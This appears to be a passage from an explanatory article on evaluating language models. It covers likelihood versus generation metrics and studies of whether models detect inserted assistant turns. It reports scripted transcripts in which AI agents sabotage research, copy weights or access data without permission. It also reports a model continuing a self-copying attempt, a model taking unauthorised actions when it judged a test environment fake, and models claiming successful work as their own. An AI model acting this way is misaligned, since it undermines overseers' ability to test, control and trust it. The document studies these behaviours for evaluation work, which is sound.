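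A stable score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't rule out bias in other tasks. When four other models suggested salaries for users with different personas, the salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between personas.

### A likelihood gap without a generation gap

Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, fine-tuned small models to answer instructions in Nepali written in Latin script. They measured the probability each model assigned to 1,000 reference answers, in bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode each byte, so lower is better). They also had the models write answers and scored the overlap with the references using chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100.

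| Model | Bits per byte | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 30.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.821 | 30.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.842 | 29.02 |

Llama had the best likelihood score in all three training runs, but its answers were no closer to the references than Qwen's. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models was 0.039 to 0.046 for likelihood and included zero for chrF++. Gemma trailed Qwen in likelihood by only half as much as Qwen trailed Llama, but its answers were clearly worse than Qwen's by chrF++.

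Text length helps explain this. An average reference has about 330 characters, so a gap of 0.042 bits per byte makes it roughly 14,000 times as likely under Llama as under Qwen. But the reference's probability is only about 10⁻⁷⁷ under Llama and 10⁻⁸¹ under Qwen, so neither model would ever generate it. Overlap is also a noisy measure, because a good answer may share few words with the single reference. No one rated the answers, so the study doesn't show which model a user would prefer.

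The two models also use different tokenizers, and Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte can favour one tokenizer over another even when the models are untrained. Pant and colleagues therefore compared Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.1-8B, since both split the references into the same tokens. The larger model was better by 0.053 bits per byte, but by only 0.68 points on chrF++, so likelihood and generation can differ in this way even when the tokenizer is the same.

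### When likelihood is the better instrument

Likelihood is the direct measure when the research question is about a model's probabilities. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, chose it to test pronouns in German because they wanted to study models "as models of language". Using likelihood also let them compare models that write text with models designed to fill gaps. Subramonian and colleagues recommend likelihood tests for applications that rely on probabilities, such as ranking existing sentences, and generation tests for applications that write text.

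Measuring likelihood also requires no judge, which is useful when automatic judges might handle neopronouns badly. And it can reveal differences too small for a pass-or-fail score to show. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the coding benchmark MBPP. For 90% of benchmarks, the change also made small models better predictors of which larger model would do best. But this advantage may not hold when the tokenizer varies. Among models trained with 85 different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks.

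Sampling is impractical for very rare outcomes, such as those studied in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), where some outputs have probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. A researcher who knows the exact output can calculate its probability for a given prompt without sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to study how often prompts might elicit dangerous chemical instructions. They caution that the probability of one answer may not reflect how often a model gives useful instructions. If a model could give the same instructions in 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the probability of any one wording would understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

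## Evaluations that continue a scripted transcript

Safety evaluators often want to know how a model behaves after something has gone wrong. To test this, they can script the start of a conversation and have the model write the next turn. In the script, the assistant might try to copy its own weights to an outside server. The earlier assistant turns have the assistant's role label, but a person or another model wrote them.

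Scripts let researchers test situations that might take millions of ordinary sessions to arise. They also start every model from the same point, so a model's own earlier choices can't make its decision harder than another model's.

When an evaluation scripts a model's earlier misconduct, the result describes what the model does after misconduct it didn't commit, but developers mainly want to know what it would do after its own. Its behavior could differ between the two cases if it treats the inserted turns as text it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues measured how well models distinguish inserted or edited assistant text from text they wrote in the current conversation.

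### Inserted answers to harmless questions

A model that refuses to continue a harmful transcript may be reacting to the harm without detecting the insertion. Wang and colleagues therefore started with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They collected 1,527 questions, worded each in seven ways, and kept a question for a given model only if the model gave the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of them consistently. A model answering at random would give seven matching answers to one question in 64, or about 24 in total, so nearly all of the 652 reflect a stable preference. Each of the eight models had a different set of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

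The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the two options:

- **Reasoning.** The model continues a chain of thought that leans towards the option and stops mid-sentence. Closed models don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, so for these the researchers used a visible block marked as thinking.
- **The opening of the answer.** The model continues a first sentence of 15 to 30 words that commits to the option.
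- **An earlier turn.** The conversation contains a complete reply in favour of the option, and the user then asks for one final answer.

In the main tests, the model under study wrote the inserted text, but in a separate conversation and under instructions to argue for a particular option, so the text was still off-policy.

Resistance is the share of cases in which GPT-5 judged that the model's final position departed from the inserted one. To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

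When the text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on the kind. It never disowned text it had really written. For inserted reasoning, it resisted in 48.6% of cases, and its balanced accuracy at detection was 67.6%. With no false alarms, this corresponds to a detection rate of about 35%:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (inserted texts flagged + own texts accepted) = ½ × (0.352 + 1.00) = 0.676.

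A model that always answered "me" would score 50%, so 67.6% is less impressive than it may seem. A "not me" answer from this model is almost certainly right, but a "me" answer is only weak evidence that the model wrote the whole text. If half of all texts contain inserted reasoning, so do 39% of the texts it labels "me".

The detection rate also depends on how researchers ask. It rose when Wang and colleagues explained how insertion works or let the model reason first, reaching 95% for inserted reasoning under the strongest version. Asking only whether the model had written every word lowered the rate.

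A warning at the start of the conversation about possible insertions raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. But it also made the model move away from 12% of its own unedited earlier answers, up from 1% without it. Evaluators who warn a model about insertions therefore change the behaviour they are measuring.

### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across models and conditions, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 detected without resisting or resisted without detecting.

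| Inserted text | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In one example, an inserted earlier turn praised manicured lawns, although the model normally prefers wildflower gardens. When asked for a final answer, the model chose the wildflowers but still accepted the inserted turn as its own, explaining that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

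A stable preference alone can produce resistance like this. A model that ignored the inserted text and always gave its usual answer would resist every insertion that argued against its preference and none that argued for it, without detecting any of them. The results resemble this pattern. For Claude Opus 4.5, inserted text that argued for the option it didn't prefer multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Its resistance also rose steeply with the consistency of its preference, while detection stayed flat.

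Style had the opposite pattern. The researchers had other models reword the inserted text without changing its position or arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a 20% detection rate to 54%, but had almost no effect on resistance once they accounted for differences between questions. Other Claude models responded similarly to style, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

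Most evaluation transcripts come from a different model, so the 9% to 35% detection range may be too low for them. Evaluators can reduce detection by making the text more typical of the model. When the model wrote the insertions with five of its ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and 0% for the other two kinds. Resistance fell by less, probably because the text still argued for the wrong option.

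Detection and resistance are partly linked for inserted reasoning. The model resisted in about 67% of the cases it flagged and 39% of those it didn't. But the researchers asked about insertion after the model had replied, so it could see any contradiction between the inserted text and its final answer. Resisting the text may have helped the model detect some of the insertions. The model cited such a contradiction in half of the earlier turns it flagged.

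In 97% of the cases where the model detected inserted reasoning, its explanation cited an unusual format, most often the visible thinking block. The model rarely writes such a block for a casual question, so the workaround for closed models may account for some of the detection. These explanations are weak evidence, though, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that such verdicts can depend on a stored plan that the model never mentions.

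Wang and colleagues also ran the test on 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell to 52.7%, which means it detected about 5% of insertions if there were still no false alarms. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. A model can therefore usually reject objectionable text but rarely report that someone else wrote it.

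### Transcripts of misconduct

The same paper includes a misalignment-continuation test, which measures whether a model continues serious misconduct already under way. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, copies model weights or accesses data without permission. Claude Sonnet 4 checked the transcripts for realism, and the researchers had them refined until they passed. The researchers cut each transcript before a late act of misconduct, and the model under test wrote one more turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged only the new turn.

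GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in less than 10% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%.

Wang and colleagues give four possible reasons for the improvement in newer models. These models may be more inclined to return to proper conduct, better at recognising misconduct, better at noticing inserted text, or better at noticing that they are being tested. Only the first two would help after a model's own misconduct.

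After each model wrote its new turn, the researchers asked whether it had written the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts. It had written none of the 500, so every no was correct, but a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. A control would require transcripts of serious misconduct that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which are hard to obtain. If it also answered no for 88% of those, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

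The harmless questions show that the model accepts its ordinary answers as its own, but they don't test whether it would also accept sabotage it had written, so that control is still missing. The 88% is therefore evidence that the model treats such transcripts as someone else's when asked, but not that it can tell whether it wrote them.

### How success and formatting change the answers

Ordinary transcripts do allow a control, because every model can produce its own. Wang and colleagues had six models do coding tasks from SWE-bench, do other agentic tasks and hold everyday chats. They then showed each model its own transcripts and those of the others, 17,835 in total, and asked about authorship with four different wordings. The original wording mentioned possible insertion, and the other three left it out, invited the model to reason, or explained insertion in detail. The table gives balanced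 accuracy for two of the models.

| Model and transcripts | Original | No mention of insertion | With reasoning | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did well on coding but was near chance on chat, while GPT-5.2 did better on chat. This is evidence against a general ability of models to recognise their own writing, which should work in both settings. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the coding transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written, which shows why a control matters.

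Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if it ended in success. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". This tendency can produce a high or low score even if a model can't recognize its own transcripts. Suppose a model claims every successful transcript and no others. If it solves 70% of its own tasks and the other models solve 40% of theirs, it accepts 70% of its own transcripts and rejects 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. With the success rates swapped, it would score 35%. Comparing only transcripts with the same outcome would remove this effect.

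The same tendency makes the 88% harder to interpret, because a model that claims good work as its own and disowns bad work would also disown misconduct, whether or not the model had committed it.

The other confound came from Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework the researchers used. When they reloaded stored conversations, Inspect could attach a tag with an encoded message identifier to turns that GPT-5.2 had written. The tag did not appear in the transcript viewer, but the model under test could read it. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that the text wasn't its own. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, it was 43% with them and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance with only 47 transcripts in each condition.

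A tag that marks one model's messages lets a model identify their origin without judging the writing, so it can make the model appear more aware than it would be with a clean transcript. This tag can't explain the 88%, because Gemini wrote those transcripts, but other traces of how researchers produced them could contribute. To find such traces, researchers need to check the exact input the model received as well as the transcript viewer.

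### Putting every model in the same conversation

In the previous test, each model's own transcripts differed from the others' in length, format and outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 14 models read the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left unchanged or replaced. Each model rated the probability that the turn came from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36, which means it tended to give replaced turns lower probabilities than original ones.

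In one conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, the assistant's replies are short and casual until a long formal list written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability that the list came from another source at 85%. GPT-4o-mini put it at 10% and described the list as consistent with the earlier messages.

The original conversations came from existing datasets, so the tested models had not written the unaltered turns either. The AUC therefore measures how well a model can detect a turn that doesn't fit the others, not how well it can identify its own writing. This ability is relevant when an evaluator edits one turn of a real conversation, but less so when the whole script comes from one source.

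When the researchers asked the models only to continue, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post on this research by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise described the ability to detect tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. Most models evidently don't mention tampering unless someone asks, but they could still react to it in what they write, since models often resisted inserted preferences without mentioning them.

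### Which way the result is wrong

A scripted test will make a model look safer than it is if the model is more willing to continue misconduct that it believes is its own. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from the testing of Claude Opus 4 that once the model believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself to another server, it generally continued, as if deferring to its past self. A model that doesn't believe it wrote the script might not continue the misconduct in the test, but could still continue misconduct it had begun itself.

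The overall rate of continued misconduct can differ widely from the rate on transcripts the model labels as its own. Suppose a model labels 88% of the transcripts as not its own and continues the misconduct in 10% of all transcripts. The rate among the other 12% could be anywhere from zero, if none of the continuations fall in that group, to 83%, if all of them do.

Reporting the two groups separately would help only if the answer about authorship doesn't depend on the model's reply. A model that has just refused to continue the transcript may answer "not me" because it refused. Researchers could avoid this by asking about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation that ends before the model's reply.

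A scripted test can also be too optimistic when the model notices nothing. Suppose a model would begin misconduct in only one of 100 situations, and would then continue it 90% of the time. In each of the other 99, it would continue a scripted beginning 5% of the time. A test that covers all 100 equally gives

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.

The test gives a rate of about 6%, although the rate after the model's own misconduct is 90%. More realistic scripts would not correct this, because the difference comes from the choice of situations. Evaluators would need to know where the model begins misconduct by itself, which they can learn only from ordinary rollouts.

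These evaluations can also overstate how often a model misbehaves in use, because a model that readily continues scripted misconduct may never begin any. A model can also become less careful when it detects that a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an analysis of the model's activations in transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of them, the activations suggested that the model represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Such a model would look worse in an unconvincing test than in real use.

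The evidence supports a limited version of the concern. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowns most scripted misconduct, and it often departs from inserted text. But on the high-stakes questions it resisted far more often than it detected anything, so its good behaviour there did not usually depend on recognising the inserted text in a way it would report. No experiment here compares how a model continues scripted misconduct with how it continues its own, so the size of the error is unknown.

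### When deployed models read turns they didn't write

In some deployments, a model does continue from assistant turns it didn't write. For example, safety classifiers monitor conversations with Claude Fable 5.1, and some flagged requests pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, which then continues the conversation. Developers can also edit earlier turns before sending a conversation to a model. Evaluations of these uses need to measure how the model reacts to such turns, so replacing them with the model's own would make the test less accurate.

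The transcripts still have to resemble those the model will receive. A synthetic record of sabotage by Gemini doesn't represent a conversation that one Claude model passes to another.

Anthropic tested the handover from Fable 5.1 to older models in simulated conversations based on about 720 scenarios. The handover happened during the conversations, so nobody had to script Fable 5.1's earlier turns. Fable 5.1 with the handover scored as slightly less aligned than Fable 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that it would have refused. This test measures the whole system, so it can't show whether the older models behave differently because another model wrote the earlier turns.

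### Resuming recorded work

Evaluators can also use records of real work instead of writing a script. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested AI agents on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying a compound from its spectra. In one experiment, they inserted tool calls, results and reasoning from a previous run into an agent's history before the agent started. The previous run had either succeeded or failed, and the inserted part ranged from its first steps to nearly the whole run.

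In domains where the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure, inserting one or two successful steps was enough to raise its success rate, and inserting steps from failed runs had little effect. In domains where the agent has to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying compounds, successful steps helped only when they covered nearly the whole run. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better context doesn't repair the agents' reasoning.

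The agents may have ignored the early steps because they didn't recognise them as their own. The gains on the procedural tasks count against a general tendency of this kind, since those agents did use inserted steps, but the harder tasks also differ in other ways. Ríos-García and colleagues link the results to the average log-probability that one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave its tokens, which was −0.20 on the procedural tasks and −0.27 on the harder ones. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76, a modest gap for such different results.

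Selection matters here too, because an agent that resumes the last step of a successful run starts from a position it might seldom reach alone. Its success rate from there is therefore weak evidence of its usual performance. This is less of a problem than in a misconduct test, because the purpose of the experiment is to find out whether good earlier steps help. A correct measurement is equally useful whoever made it, but a model may have good reason to treat its own misconduct differently from someone else's.

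Evaluations can also replay real user conversations, which contain requests, files and errors that are difficult to invent. But the assistant's turns usually come from an older model. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Williams, Raymond and Carroll that replays transcripts from other models in this way. When the new model answers the user's first message, its context contains no replies from another model, but by the tenth message it contains nine that the new model might never have given.

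Having the new model rewrite the old model's replies would create another mismatch, because the user's later messages respond to the original replies. Suppose the old model suggested a repair and the user reported that it had failed. If the new model suggests a different repair, the user's report no longer makes sense. Simulated users can respond to what the new model says, but this loses some of the realism that made the recording useful.

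Anthropic uses real internal sessions sparingly to start its automated behavioural audits. Its system card says this is because they can tie an audit too closely to one situation, and because one model's transcripts are off-distribution for a new model. But some audits do continue real sessions in which a model acted destructively. These test whether a new model would make matters worse from the same point, but not whether it would have reached that point.

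### Newer models

The most detailed measurements of detection are of Claude Opus 4.5, which is several versions old. For newer Claude models, Anthropic reports a score for "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which measures concerning behaviour after an investigator model has added harmful assistant turns to the conversation. Anthropic audited each model with about 4,100 investigations and gave this score only to those in which the investigator inserted text. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The investigator sometimes also inserted thinking text, which commercial users can't do.

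This score measures something closer to resistance than to detection. A model could improve its score by behaving better or by getting better at noticing inserted turns, and the score doesn't show which of these happened.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than previous models, yet was slightly more susceptible to inserted turns than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't automatically improve the score. However, a model may notice that it is being tested without noticing that a turn was inserted, and other differences between the models could have affected either result.

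In another test in Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 graded identical transcripts of unacceptable behaviour after being told either that a Claude model or that another company's model had written them. Any difference in the grades therefore had to come from what the model was told about authorship. It was more lenient when told that Claude was the author, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

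Evaluators could use the same design for misconduct by telling a model that a script is either its own earlier work or another model's, then comparing what it does next. The effect on actions could differ from the small effect on grades, because continuing misconduct is a different task from judging it. The model might also not believe the label.
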